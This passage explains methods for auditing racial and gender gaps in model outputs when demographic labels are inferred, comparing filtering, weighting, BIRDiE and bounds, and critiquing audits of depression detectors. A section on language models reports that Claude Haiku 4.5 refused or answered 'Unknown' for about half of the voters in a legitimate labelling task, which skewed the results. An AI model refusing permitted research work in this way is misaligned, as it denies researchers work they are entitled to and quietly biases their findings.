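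An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race can estimate how many people of each group a filter has dropped by adding up the dropped users' probabilities of belonging to that group. In the three-band example, each of the 200 dropped users has a 0.50 probability of being Black, so about 100 of them are Black. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In North Carolina, the company's probabilities added up to 16% fewer Black voters than there were, even before anyone converted them to labels.

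### Two kinds of bias

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the error that a filter causes. They call the measured rate a thresholded estimate, because it uses only people whose probability exceeds a threshold q. For a group u, the error consists of two parts:

- Mixing bias comes from people who have label u but do not belong to the group. It depends on how their results differ from those of correctly labelled members.
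- Selection bias comes from members of the group who do not have label u, either because the filter dropped them or because they got the other label. It depends on how their results differ from those of the members who have it.

Write Δ₁(u) for the average result of people wrongly labelled u minus that of members correctly labelled u. Write Δ₂(u) for the average result of members without label u minus that of members with it. The formula of Chen and colleagues has three terms, which simplify to

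measured rate − true rate = Δ₁(u) × (1 − purity of u) − Δ₂(u) × (share of group u without label u)

The error in the estimated gap between two groups is the error for one group minus the error for the other. A stricter filter usually reduces the part of each group's error that comes from mislabeled users, because a smaller share of the users it keeps are mislabeled. But it also leaves more of the group's members unlabeled, which gives more weight to any difference between labeled and unlabeled members.

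In the three-band example, the mixing bias is zero because the detector flags Black and White users in the same band equally often. The Black users without the label "Black" are the 100 in the middle band and the 14 in the bottom band, or 54% of all Black users. The detector flags 9.4% of them, compared with 30% of those labelled Black, so Δ₂ is −20.6 points. Multiplying 20.6 by 0.54 gives an error of 11.1 points, which is the difference between the measured 30% and the true 18.9%. For White users, the same calculation gives an error of −0.7 points.

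The four conditions listed earlier, under which hard labels overstate a gap, follow from this formula. Selection bias enlarges the gap under the first two, and mixing bias enlarges it under the last two. But mixing bias usually shrinks a gap, because wrongly labelled people tend to have results more like those of their actual group.

A strict confidence filter usually gives a group's label to fewer people than belong to the group. Whenever that happens, the share of the group left unlabeled is larger than the share of labeled people who don't belong to it, so selection bias tends to outweigh the bias from mislabeling.

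Chen and colleagues tested three confidence cut-offs on 17 million mortgage applications. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. It also overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants even more. The measured approval rate for White applicants stayed close to the true rate, but the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low, because those who still had a label lived in areas dominated by their own group, where approvals were rarer.

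The error was smaller at 0.5 because mixing bias, which shrank the gaps, offset more of the selection bias. Chen and colleagues warn that this balance was particular to the data and does not show that a low cut-off is generally better. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were less segregated, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Without people's true race, an auditor cannot know which cut-off gives the smallest error. The researchers suggest a weighted estimate that drops nobody.

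This test used location rather than text, and neighbourhoods are linked to income, which affects mortgage approval, so selection bias was likely to be large. With text, the size of the bias depends on whether the audited model treats people differently when their language is most typical of their group. A depression or hate-speech detector plausibly does, because its input is the same text used to infer race or gender, but the mortgage data can't show how large the effect would be.

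### Keeping only users on whom two classifiers agree

Some researchers filter users by agreement between two classifiers instead of by probability. This works well if the classifiers make independent mistakes. Suppose 10% of users are Black, and each classifier labels 80% of Black users and 80% of White users correctly. With one classifier, 31% of the users labelled Black are Black. If both have to agree, they correctly label 64% of Black users and wrongly label 4% of White users Black, so the share of users labelled Black who are Black rises to 64%. The rule leaves 32% of users without a label. If both classifiers made the same mistakes, they would always agree and that share would stay at 31%.

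*Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* used this rule to compare what different groups wrote about #MeToo. One classifier was a unigram model applied to each user's latest 200 tweets. The other used the popular accounts each user followed, such as those of websites whose audiences had a known racial make-up. If the two disagreed, the researchers recorded the user's race as "unknown". About 65% of the 256,650 users received a label.

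The researchers wanted to label fewer people but label them correctly, and wrote that they were "reasonably sure that our label is correct". The purities given earlier support this only for White users. Just half of the users labelled Black, 52.2% of those labelled Hispanic and a fifth of those labelled Asian had reported belonging to that group, so classifiers can agree and still leave many wrong labels. The rule also found only 19.4% of the Hispanic users and 32.4% of the Asian users.

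One likely reason is that the two classifiers share some mistakes. The accounts people follow and the words they write both reflect their interests, so both classifiers could mislabel a White user who follows and discusses mostly Black musicians. The rule also favours people who are typical of their group in both whom they follow and what they write. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers fail mainly on users without clear identifying features, and they suspect that the labels match how other users would perceive someone, for instance from the skin tone of an emoji.

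In the study, racism was the most distinctive topic among both the women and the men labelled Black. Black users may well have written about it more than others, but a unigram model can also use words about racism as evidence that a user is Black. Black users who rarely mentioned racism would then be more likely to be labelled "unknown", which would make the topic look more distinctive of Black users than it was.

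## Correcting for label error, tested where true race is known

Filtering makes inferred labels more accurate by discarding users. Other methods keep every user and change how the auditor calculates the gap. Each of these relies on an assumption about how race, the clues to race and the audited model's result are related, and an assumption that holds for surnames may not hold for text.

### Weighting by probability

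Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimate as an alternative to hard labels. A user with a 0.7 probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black user and 0.3 of a White user. The estimated flag rate for group u is

rate for u = Σ_i p_iu Ŷ_i / Σ_i p_iu

where p_iu is the probability that user i belongs to group u, and Ŷ_i is 1 if the detector flags user i and 0 if it does not.

In the three-band example, the detector flags 35 of the users with a 0.02 probability of being Black, 20 of those with 0.50 and 30 of those with 0.97. The weighted estimates are

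Black users: (0.02 × 35 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.97 × 30) / 211 = 18.9%

White users: (0.98 × 35 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.03 × 30) / 789 = 5.7%

This gives the true gap of 13.1 points, whereas the 0.95 filter gave 25. The estimate is exact because flagging in this example depends only on the text, and within each band the detector flags Black and White users equally often.

If it did not, the estimate would be wrong by an amount that Chen and colleagues derive. Write Z for the information the classifier uses to infer race. In a large sample,

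estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(A = u, Ŷ | Z)] / Pr(A = u)

The covariance is positive if the detector flags members of group u more often than other people with the same classifier score. Suppose the detector still flags 20 users in the middle band, but 15 of them are Black and 5 are White. The auditor sees the same data as before, so the weighted estimate is still 13.1 points, but the true gap is now 16.1. Weighting understates a gap if the group flagged more often overall is also flagged more often among people with the same score, and overstates it if that group is flagged less often among them.

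McCartan, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that weighting suits audits of algorithms, as long as the race classifier uses all the information the algorithm uses. A depression detector that uses only posts has to treat two users with identical posts identically, whatever their race. But a unigram race classifier ignores word order, which the detector may use, so Black and White users with the same word counts can get different results. Ordinary calibration doesn't rule this out, because it only makes the race probabilities right on average, and weighting needs them to be right among flagged users and among unflagged users separately.

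Recall needs a stronger assumption, because it also depends on who is really depressed. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that weighting gives the right gap in recall if the decision and the true condition are together unrelated to race among people with the same clues. Reading the same text as the detector takes care of the decision but not of the condition. Suppose 400 users have posts that give each of them a 0.50 probability of being Black, and the detector flags half of them:

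| | Black users | White users |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Depressed, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Not depressed, not flagged | 60 | 80 |

Weighting gives the correct share flagged, 50% for each group, but it misses the gap in recall. True recall is 60% for Black users and 75% for White users, while the weighted estimate is 67% (120 out of 180) for both, because every user counts equally towards each group. Weighted estimates of the false positive rate and F1 have the same problem.

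To estimate recall correctly, the auditor would need the probability of being Black given both the posts and the diagnosis. For depressed users whom the detector missed, that probability is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, not 0.50. A classifier can learn this only from people whose race, posts and diagnosis the researcher knows, and an auditor with data on enough such people would have little need to infer race.

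### BIRDiE and the opposite assumption

Weighting assumes that, among people with the same clue, race makes no difference to the result. McCartan and colleagues developed BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which instead assumes that the clue makes no difference among people of the same race. They designed it for surnames and use party registration as an example. Weighting requires that Black and White voters named Smith in one area are equally likely to register with a party. BIRDiE requires that White voters in that area are equally likely to register with it whether they are named Smith or Thomas, which is much easier to believe.

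Under BIRDiE's assumption, the rate among people with probability p of being Black is

rate = p × b + (1 − p) × w

where b and w are the true rates for Black and White people. Suppose a detector flags 5.3% of users in the 0.02 band, 12.5% in the 0.50 band and 19.55% in the 0.97 band. The rate rises by 14.25 points as p rises by 0.95, so the full gap between p = 0 and p = 1 is 14.25 / 0.95, or 15 points. The weighted estimate from the same data is 9 points. If flagging depends only on race, 15 is correct, and if it depends only on text, 9 is correct. These flag rates fit both explanations equally well, so the auditor has to choose between them on other grounds.

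With real data the rates rarely fall exactly on a line, and people also differ by area. BIRDiE therefore estimates the gap in repeated steps:

1. Start with each person's race probabilities from BISG.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to estimate the rate for each race.
3. Update each person's probabilities in light of that person's own result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

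Suppose current estimates are that 70% of Black voters and 20% of White voters are Democrats. If a voter starts with a 0.50 probability of being Black, that probability rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 0.78, if the voter is a Democrat and falls to 0.27 if not. More elaborate versions let the rates for each race vary by area.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with hard labels, and 47.9 and 48.5 with two versions of BIRDiE, all using the same BISG probabilities.

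BIRDiE can fail even with surnames, for example when an employer discriminates against a name itself or a campaign uses surnames to decide whom to contact. It can also fail with broad categories such as "Asian" if the groups within them have different surnames and different outcomes. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. *ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race from lists of names, stresses that BIRDiE also needs calibrated probabilities, as weighting does.

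BIRDiE's assumption fails by design for text that the audited model also reads, because the assumption would require the detector to flag all Black users equally often whatever they wrote. In the three-band example, where only the text matters, a straight line fitted to all 1,000 users gives a gap of 22 points instead of 13.1.

A platform that knows its users' surnames could still use BIRDiE to audit a detector that doesn't use surnames. It could also estimate recall by treating each combination of diagnosis and flag as a separate outcome. That would require surnames to be unrelated to both diagnosis and flag among people of the same race and area. Outside auditors working with pseudonymous accounts can't do this because they don't have the surnames.

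### Bounds without either assumption

An auditor who trusts neither assumption can still calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data. Kallus and colleagues give formulas for these bounds. In a band where a share p of users are Black and the detector flags a share f, the Black share of the flagged users must lie between

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/f) and min(1, p/f)

In the three-band example, simple counting gives the same answer:

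| Probability of being Black | Black users | White users | Flagged users | Fewest flagged users who are Black | Most flagged users who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14 | 686 | 35 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.97 | 97 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| All | 211 | 789 | 85 | 27 | 64 |

The top band contains only three White users, so at least 27 of its 30 flagged users are Black. At most 14 of the flagged users in the bottom band are Black. If 27 of the 85 flagged users are Black, the detector flags 27 of the 211 Black users (12.8%) and 58 of the 789 White users (7.4%), a gap of 5.4 percentage points. If 64 are Black, the rates are 30.3% and 2.7%, a gap of 27.7 points.

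The auditor can therefore be sure that the detector flags Black users more often, but not how much more often. The range includes both the true gap of 13.1 points and the 25 points that the filter produced. The extremes are implausible, though. For the gap to reach 27.7 points, the detector would have to flag all 14 Black users in the bottom band and only 21 of the 686 White users there, although the classifier can't tell the two groups apart.

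Real data often give wider ranges. Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges for the racial gap in approvals among 14,903 mortgage applications, inferring race from the applicant's county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap, but all of them also included zero. The ranges were much narrower in their study of drug dosing, where genetic data predicted race very well.

Bounds on recall can be almost useless when the clues are weak. In the example with 400 users, anywhere from 20 to 100 of the depressed users the detector flagged could be Black, and anywhere from none to 60 of those it missed. Recall for White users could be as much as 75 points higher or lower than for Black users.

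*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calculated similar bounds by combining a company's data with public data such as a census. In 25,000 simulated audits, the bounds always contained the true value. The paper also tested the average of all possible gaps as a single estimate. This estimate was close to right on average, but its errors in individual audits had a spread of about 15 points, which is larger than many of the gaps an auditor would hope to detect. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method would not work directly on thousands of words.

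Bounds require no assumptions about who gets flagged, but they still depend on the race probabilities. If only 85% of the users in the top band were Black, the band would contain 15 White users instead of 3, and the lower limit would fall.

### Correcting with a sample of self-reported labels

A small sample of users who have reported their race lets the auditor measure the classifier's errors and correct for them. The simplest correction reverses the shrinkage formula:

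true gap = measured gap / (purity of group 1 + purity of group 2 − 1)

With purities of 0.60 and 0.95, the auditor divides the measured gap by 0.55 (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), so a gap of 11 points becomes 20. With several groups, the auditor makes a confusion table that gives the share of each true group among the people with each label, then inverts the table by solving one equation per label.

The correction magnifies chance errors. If the auditor has checked 100 users labelled Black and found that 60 are Black, the true purity could plausibly be from 0.50 to 0.70, which puts the corrected gap between 17 and 24 points. Errors are magnified much more when the labels are poor. With the error rates of Wood-Doughty and colleagues' DistilBERT model and the racial mix of the survey panel, only 11% of users labelled Hispanic are Hispanic, compared with 4% of those labelled White. A chance error of one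 point in the rate for users labelled Hispanic would become an error of about 14 points in the corrected rate.

Inverting a single confusion table also assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the result. In the earlier example where the classifier relied entirely on writing style, the true gap was 12 points and the measured gap was 30. The purities were 83% and 64%, so the correction divides 30 by 0.476 and gives 63 points, roughly doubling a gap that was already too large.

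The remedy is to tabulate label errors separately for each detector result. To compare flag rates, the auditor needs to know what share of the users labelled Black are Black, both among flagged users and among unflagged users. For recall, the auditor needs the same shares among depressed users the detector flagged and among those it missed. A sample of people without depression doesn't help with recall, however large it is.

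Another way to use the sample keeps the classifier's probabilities and adds a correction for their errors. The auditor picks users at random, asks them their race, and estimates the number of flagged Black users as

Σ_i p_i Ŷ_i + Σ_(sampled i) (A_i − p_i) Ŷ_i / π_i

Here p_i is the probability that user i is Black, A_i is 1 if the user reports being Black and 0 if not, and π_i is the chance that the auditor would sample that user. The first sum covers all users. The second measures how far off the probabilities were for the sampled users and scales that error up to all users. Dropping Ŷ_i from both sums gives the number of Black users, and dividing the original total by this number gives their flag rate.

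In the version of the three-band example where 15 of the 20 flagged users in the middle band are Black, the detector flags about 45 Black users in total, but the flagged users' probabilities of being Black add up to only 40. If the auditor surveys one user in five, the sample will include, on average, about nine flagged users who are Black, while the probabilities for all flagged users in the sample will add up to eight. Multiplying the difference of one by five and adding the result to 40 gives 45.

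This approach is called design-based because it relies on how the auditor drew the sample, not on assumptions about the classifier's errors, so it works even if those errors are closely related to the result. But in this example the standard error of the corrected number is about 5, as large as the correction. The auditor could get a more precise estimate by surveying all 85 flagged users and a fraction of the rest, since the method allows users to have different chances of being surveyed as long as the auditor knows those chances.

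The hard part is getting the sample, because its users must come from the audited population and those who answer must not differ from those who don't. Otherwise, π_i no longer describes who ended up in the sample. Auditors who use a depression dataset without names or accounts can't contact anyone in it. They can borrow error rates from another study, but those rates change with the mix of users, the year and the classifier's training data.

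### Hard labels, weighting and BIRDiE on the same voters

Pipal and colleagues compared these methods on 19,998 North Carolina voters. They selected 5,000 voters who had reported being White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian, plus 2,000 who had chosen another category. The voter file also gave party and year of birth, so the researchers could calculate the true gaps between groups in party registration and age. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4% of White voters, a gap of 52.9 points. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters.

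The researchers inferred race from names with ten tools or settings. A program called WRU applied BISG to surnames alone, surnames and counties, or surnames and census tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people). Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on names in voter files. The researchers gave the three language models each voter's full name and the country. The next table shows the results of using each tool's hard labels. Coverage and accuracy are calculated for the 17,998 voters in the four main groups.

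| Tool | Coverage | Correct among those labelled | Black–White gap in Democratic registration (true: 52.9 points) | White–Black gap in age (true: 4.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname | 99.9% | 63.5% | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| WRU, surname and county | 99.5% | 70.7% | 23.1 | 1.7 |
| WRU, surname and tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 18.5 | 4.8 |
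| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 33.8 | 10.3 |

Three other tools were right for 63.5% to 73.7% of the voters they labelled. Every set of hard labels in the table understated the registration gap, by 36% (Haiku) to 65% (Qwen). The accuracy of the labels poorly predicted the size of the error in the estimated gaps. Pyethnicity was more accurate than WRU with tracts but gave a slightly worse estimate of the registration gap, and Haiku had the most accurate labels but gave by far the worst estimate of the age gap.

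The choice of method mattered more than the choice of tool. Here are the registration gaps that three methods gave with the same WRU probabilities:

| Information about each voter | Hard labels | Weighting | BIRDiE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Surname and county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| Surname and tract | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |

BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap of 52.9 points each time, even with surnames alone. Weighting understated the gap by 58% to 81%, a range that includes a version using pyethnicity's probabilities. Weighting did worse than hard labels because it assumes that Black and White voters with the same surname and neighbourhood vote alike, when they actually vote very differently.

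BIRDiE's success depended partly on its settings. These results come from a version that assumes one registration rate per race for the whole state. When Pipal and colleagues let the rates vary by county, the version with surnames alone understated the gap by 9 to 12 points, because half the counties had fewer than 79 voters in the sample. The versions that also used tracts all stayed within about 2 points of the truth. An auditor can compare such versions without knowing anyone's race. If they disagree, the estimate is fragile, although agreement doesn't prove it is right.

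More accurate labels did not clearly help BIRDiE. The researchers used each language model's answer to update the BISG probabilities, which raised the share of correct labels from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. But BIRDiE then underestimated the registration gaps by 3 to 5 points. The update counts the evidence from the surname twice, because it treats the model's answer as independent of the surname even though the model's input included it.

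*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that language models reduced an error that BISG introduces into estimates of racial gaps. The error arises because BISG labels many Black voters in wealthy areas White. A small classifier trained on the language models' labels also produced well-calibrated probabilities. Weighting and BIRDiE both need these probabilities, which labels alone do not provide.

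### When a language model declines to answer

Haiku's 89.3% accuracy overstates its performance because it labelled only about half of the voters. If every missing label counts as an error, its accuracy falls to 45.1%. On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of voters for whom pyethnicity's confidence was highest, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

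The missing labels were also unevenly distributed, with Haiku labelling 82% of Hispanic voters but only 25% of Black voters. When it labelled a voter Black, it was right 95.8% of the time, but it correctly identified only 17% of all Black voters, about the same share as WRU did using surnames alone.

The age gap shows how much damage this can do. Pipal and colleagues split the error into two parts:

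total error = (gap with inferred labels − gap with true labels, both among labelled voters) + (gap with true labels among labelled voters − gap with true labels among all voters)

The first bracket is the effect of wrong labels, and the second is the effect of missing ones. Haiku overstated the age gap by 6.0 years, of which missing labels caused 4.4. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Those it refused outright to label were younger, averaging 47.5. One possible reason is that distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people, but the study can't confirm this.

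No correction based on a single confusion table can fix this error, because it comes from who is missing within each race. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's brought the age gap to within 0.1 years of the truth. But for the same people, it understated the registration gap by 26 points, up from 19 with Haiku alone, because some of the added labels were wrong.

Small changes to the request also changed who got a label. In a test on 2,000 voters, adding the voter's county cut Haiku's coverage from 54% to 31%, even though county should make race easier to infer. One wording of the request left 99% of voters without a label. The researchers suspect that Haiku declines more often when a request seems to be about an identifiable person. If so, Haiku could decline even more often when a request includes someone's posts and username than when it includes only a name.

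### From names to text

The size of these errors does not carry over to text, because a surname has little direct influence on which party someone joins, while a person's posts determine a depression detector's output. Weighting failed badly for party registration, but it could work well for estimating the share of users a detector flags if the race classifier captures everything in the posts that the detector uses. BIRDiE's estimates were close for party registration, but the method has no such justification when both models use the same posts.

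Neither method can be relied on to correct recall and false positive rates when race is inferred from text. The remaining options are to calculate bounds on these rates or to measure them in a sample of users whose race and diagnosis are known.

The findings on accuracy and refusals do apply to text. The users a language model declines to label from their posts are likely to be those who write little or in an ambiguous style, and a detector may well treat these users differently from others.

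### What an audit should report

Tomar proposes nine items that an audit should disclose when demographic data are incomplete. The audit would list every method it considered for making the model fairer, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that made identical predictions. To help readers judge the result, it would report how much the result changes when the auditor reruns the whole audit with complete labels, how many people have no label, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. To show who is harmed, it would report the gaps for combined groups such as Black women, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the identity of that group changes between runs.

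In Tomar's experiments on census data, hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different people, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but without the reruns a reader might blame the missing labels for changes that may be ordinary noise.

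New York City's Local Law 144 already requires audits of automated hiring tools to report results by sex, race and combinations of the two, and to state how many people's sex or race is unknown.

Tomar studied labels that were missing, not labels that were wrong. Pipal and colleagues add that researchers should report coverage and accuracy together, compare tools on the same people, and keep the exact model version, instructions and raw answers, because companies change or retire their models. For an audit that infers race or gender from text, the problems with each correction suggest some further items:

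- the share of users without a label at each level of the audited model's result, and whether a filter, a refusal or an "Unknown" caused it
- a confusion table from users similar to those in the audit, split by the audited model's result and, for recall, limited to true cases
- the gap as measured with hard labels and with weighting, along with the bounds
- which posts and other information each of the two models read
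- the assumption behind the main estimate, and the direction of the error if it is false

These items need only extra calculation, except for the confusion table, which requires asking people their race or gender. Without that table, an auditor can report how much the estimates disagree but not which is closest to the truth.

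## Audits of depression detectors

Aguirre and colleagues audited depression detectors on two Twitter datasets and inferred users' race and gender from the same tweets the detectors used as input. They wrote that no earlier study had measured how well such detectors work for different demographic groups. Later studies used self-reported demographic labels, so their results can be used to check which of the earlier findings were correct.

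### The datasets and the demographic labels

The smaller dataset, CLPsych, contains 475 controls and 475 users who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression. Its creators searched tweets from 2008 to 2013 for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with". Clinical and computational researchers then read the matches and removed statements that did not look genuine, but nobody checked the diagnoses. The larger dataset, Multitask, has 1,400 depressed users and 1,400 controls, found in the same way. It includes each user's full public history, while CLPsych has at most 3,000 tweets per user. Only 110 users appear in both.

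Both datasets already relied on inferred labels before the audit. Their creators inferred users' age and gender from their text, then chose controls who resembled the depressed users in both. They did not match on race, so the share of users with depression can differ between racial groups.

For race, Aguirre and colleagues used a unigram model from Wood-Doughty and colleagues and reported its accuracy as 82.3%. They do not say which version they used. They describe its training data as a combination of annotated and self-reported datasets, but the versions trained on both labelled only 75% to 77% of the survey participants correctly. The 82.3% matches the version trained only on annotated users, whose published accuracy of 83.2% appears to have two digits swapped. This matters because that version recognised only half of the Black users and very few of the Hispanic users.

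For gender, they trained a new model of the same design on the users Burger and colleagues had labelled through their blogs. It correctly classified 83.3% of users from the same source. They then kept only users whose predicted race and gender each had a probability above 0.95. This left so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that they merged the three groups into one, people of color.

The detector was also a logistic regression. It combined weighted word counts with three other summaries of a user's tweets: 50 topics, the 64 categories of a psychological dictionary called LIWC, and the average of the tweets' word vectors, each of which represents a word's meaning as 200 numbers. The race classifier and the detector were similar models applied to the same text, so their errors are probably related.

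Before testing the detector, Aguirre and colleagues checked whether the datasets were representative. They estimated the expected demographic mix from the make-up of US Twitter users and the rates of depression in two national surveys. Both surveys found depression almost twice as common among women as among men. One found no clear racial difference, and the other found it 1.25 times as common among White adults as among other groups. By either estimate, both datasets had too many women and White users and too few men and Hispanic users. The CLPsych training set had no Hispanic men.

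The result for Hispanic users is hard to interpret because, if the race classifier recognises very few of them, it would find almost none even in a representative dataset. When users were labelled by name instead of text, there were again too few Hispanic users, which supports the conclusion that they are underrepresented. But the name labels reversed other results, with too many men and Black users and too few women and White users.

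### Scores by group

Aguirre and colleagues drew a random training set from the users, allowing the same user to appear more than once. They trained a detector on it, calculated its F1 for each group, and repeated the process 100 times. The table gives the average F1 with the published 95% confidence intervals.

| | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 ± 0.005 | 0.84 ± 0.002 |
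| Women of color | 0.41 ± 0.013 | 0.91 ± 0.003 |
| White men | 0.74 ± 0.008 | 0.83 ± 0.005 |
| Men of color | 0.76 ± 0.035 | 0.45 ± 0.016 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that depression detectors perform worse on people of color, but the table is better evidence of unstable results for small groups than of a consistent gap. If we average the scores for men and women, the detectors do score lower on people of color than on White users in both datasets. But women of color account for the whole difference in CLPsych, and men of color account for it in Multitask. Women of color have the lowest score of any group in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask.

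The paper's abstract has two versions. One describes performance as "systematically" different for underrepresented groups, but Aguirre and colleagues left that word out of the version in the conference proceedings.

The confidence intervals make the scores look more certain than they are. They are so narrow that they probably give the margin of error for the average of 100 runs, which shrinks with more runs even if the users stay the same. If so, the range covering most single runs would be ten times as wide, or about ±0.35 for men of color in CLPsych. The intervals also leave out labelling error, because every run used the same race and gender labels.

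Some of the differences could arise because F1 also depends on how common depression is in each group. Half of each dataset is depressed overall, but the share among people of color could be quite different. The low scores are strange for a detector that works at all. Flagging people by coin toss gives an F1 of 0.50 in a group where half of the users are depressed, and 0.41 in a group where 35% are. Flagging everyone in the first group gives 0.67.

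Aguirre and colleagues also averaged the gaps in error rates over all pairs of groups, which avoids this problem. The average gap for equalized odds was 0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask. These averages do not show which group the detector serves worst. They would also be above zero for a perfectly fair detector, because rates measured on small groups differ by chance and the averages count every difference as positive. For a second measure, which the paper calls equal opportunity, the average gaps were 0.25 and 0.18. The paper defines this measure by false positive rates, but Hardt and colleagues defined it by recall, so it is unclear which rate these figures compare.

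Wrong labels alone could explain the low scores only if the labelling errors were related to depression or the detector's decisions. If they were unrelated, the F1 for each label would be a weighted average of the F1 scores of the groups mixed into it, so a score of 0.41 would require at least one real group with an F1 of 0.41 or less. Related errors could produce a score that low even if every real group had a higher F1. For example, the classifier could have selected the women of color for whom the detector works worst, as a high-confidence filter tends to do when the detector performs poorly on a group's most typical language.

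### More data, balanced data and different words

Aguirre and colleagues tested whether the detector did worse on people of color because its training data included too few of them. They trained it on equal numbers of users from each group and gradually added more. Scores rose for every group, but at equal numbers the detector still made more errors on people of color than on White users. Once the researchers had used everyone in the smaller groups, adding users from the larger groups kept raising the smaller groups' scores, so some signs of depression seem to carry over between groups.

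They also changed the mix of users in Multitask. One version matched the mix expected from a national survey, and another had the same number of users in every group.

| F1 in Multitask | All users | Matched to survey | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

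The table uses the survey that found more depression among White adults. Using the other survey changed no score by more than 0.02.

Both changes roughly halved the gap between White men and men of color, from 38 points to 18 and 20. With the survey mix, the score for men of color rose by 11 points and the score for White men fell by 9. With equal groups, men of color gained only 3 points and White men lost 15, so the gap narrowed mostly because the detector got worse for White men. The average gap for equalized odds barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.12. The researchers balanced the data by inferred labels, so groups that looked equal in size may not have been.

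A third test concerned the signs of depression themselves. Earlier research had found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns, so Aguirre and colleagues calculated the share of each user's tweets that contained a word such as "I" or "we". In CLPsych, depressed White users used these words more than White controls did, but there was no clear difference among people of color. In Multitask, the difference was missing only among men of color. Results also varied for words about anger, anxiety and negative emotion. However, a real difference is harder to detect in a small group, and men of color were the smallest group in Multitask.

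Detectors trained separately on each type of feature all scored lowest on women of color in CLPsych, between 0.41 and 0.47, so the low score did not depend on one type of feature. But the detectors all used the same users and the same inferred labels, so the result does not show whether the labels were right.

### Three ways of labelling the users

Aguirre and colleagues knew that labelling errors could distort their results, so they compared three methods:

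- The high-confidence filter described above.
- Separate tweets, which kept all users but split each user's tweets at random. One half went to the demographic classifiers and the other half to the depression detector.
- Names, for which the creators of CLPsych gave permission to recover the names of 622 users. Classifiers then guessed race and gender from the name alone.

With all three methods, people of color generally scored lower than White users. The main paper presents the results from the high-confidence filter, which gave the largest differences between groups. The researchers judged that the detectors performed similarly under each method and chose to present the filtered results because that method needed the least computation.

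The filter cannot be the only reason for the lower scores, because they remained when the researchers kept everyone. Individual tweets that mislead both models cannot be the only reason either, because the scores were also lower in the second test, where the models used different tweets. Lasting habits such as dialect could still affect both models.

The names are the most useful check because a name classifier doesn't use a person's writing. Its errors are therefore more likely to be unrelated to the detector's results. Such errors tend to shrink a gap, so a gap that remains despite them is some evidence of a real difference. But 622 users is a small sample once it is split by race, gender and depression, and the researchers call this analysis limited. They had names only for CLPsych, so no name-based check supports the low score for men of color in Multitask.

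The three methods agree only that people of color generally score lower. Their agreement doesn't confirm the size of any gap or which group has it. All three also rely on guesses, and nobody compared any of the labels with what users would say about themselves.

Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot fully rule out confounding factors" such as noisy labels. They add that the filter and the statistical tests strengthen their conclusions. But the tests account only for chance differences between runs, and the filter can enlarge a gap.

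They went ahead because companies were already using such technology. They cite a company that monitors children's online activity, and dashboards based on these methods that were starting to reach patients and clinicians. They preferred an imperfect analysis to none and hoped others would follow with better data. That is a good reason to publish a first audit, but the figures aren't precise enough to rank groups.

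### What the misclassified users wrote about

In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, two of the researchers reexamined the same data using a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021). The model assigned some of the 50 topics to depression, some to demographic groups and some to neither. Aguirre and Dredze then compared how common each topic was among depressed users and controls.

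Many of the topics associated with depression had no obvious connection to it. One consisted of the names of the members of the boy band One Direction, and another was about the band 5 Seconds of Summer. Among men of color, both topics were strongly associated with depression, while the topic about mental health was not. Aguirre and Dredze conclude that the depressed men of color in Multitask were too few to be representative.

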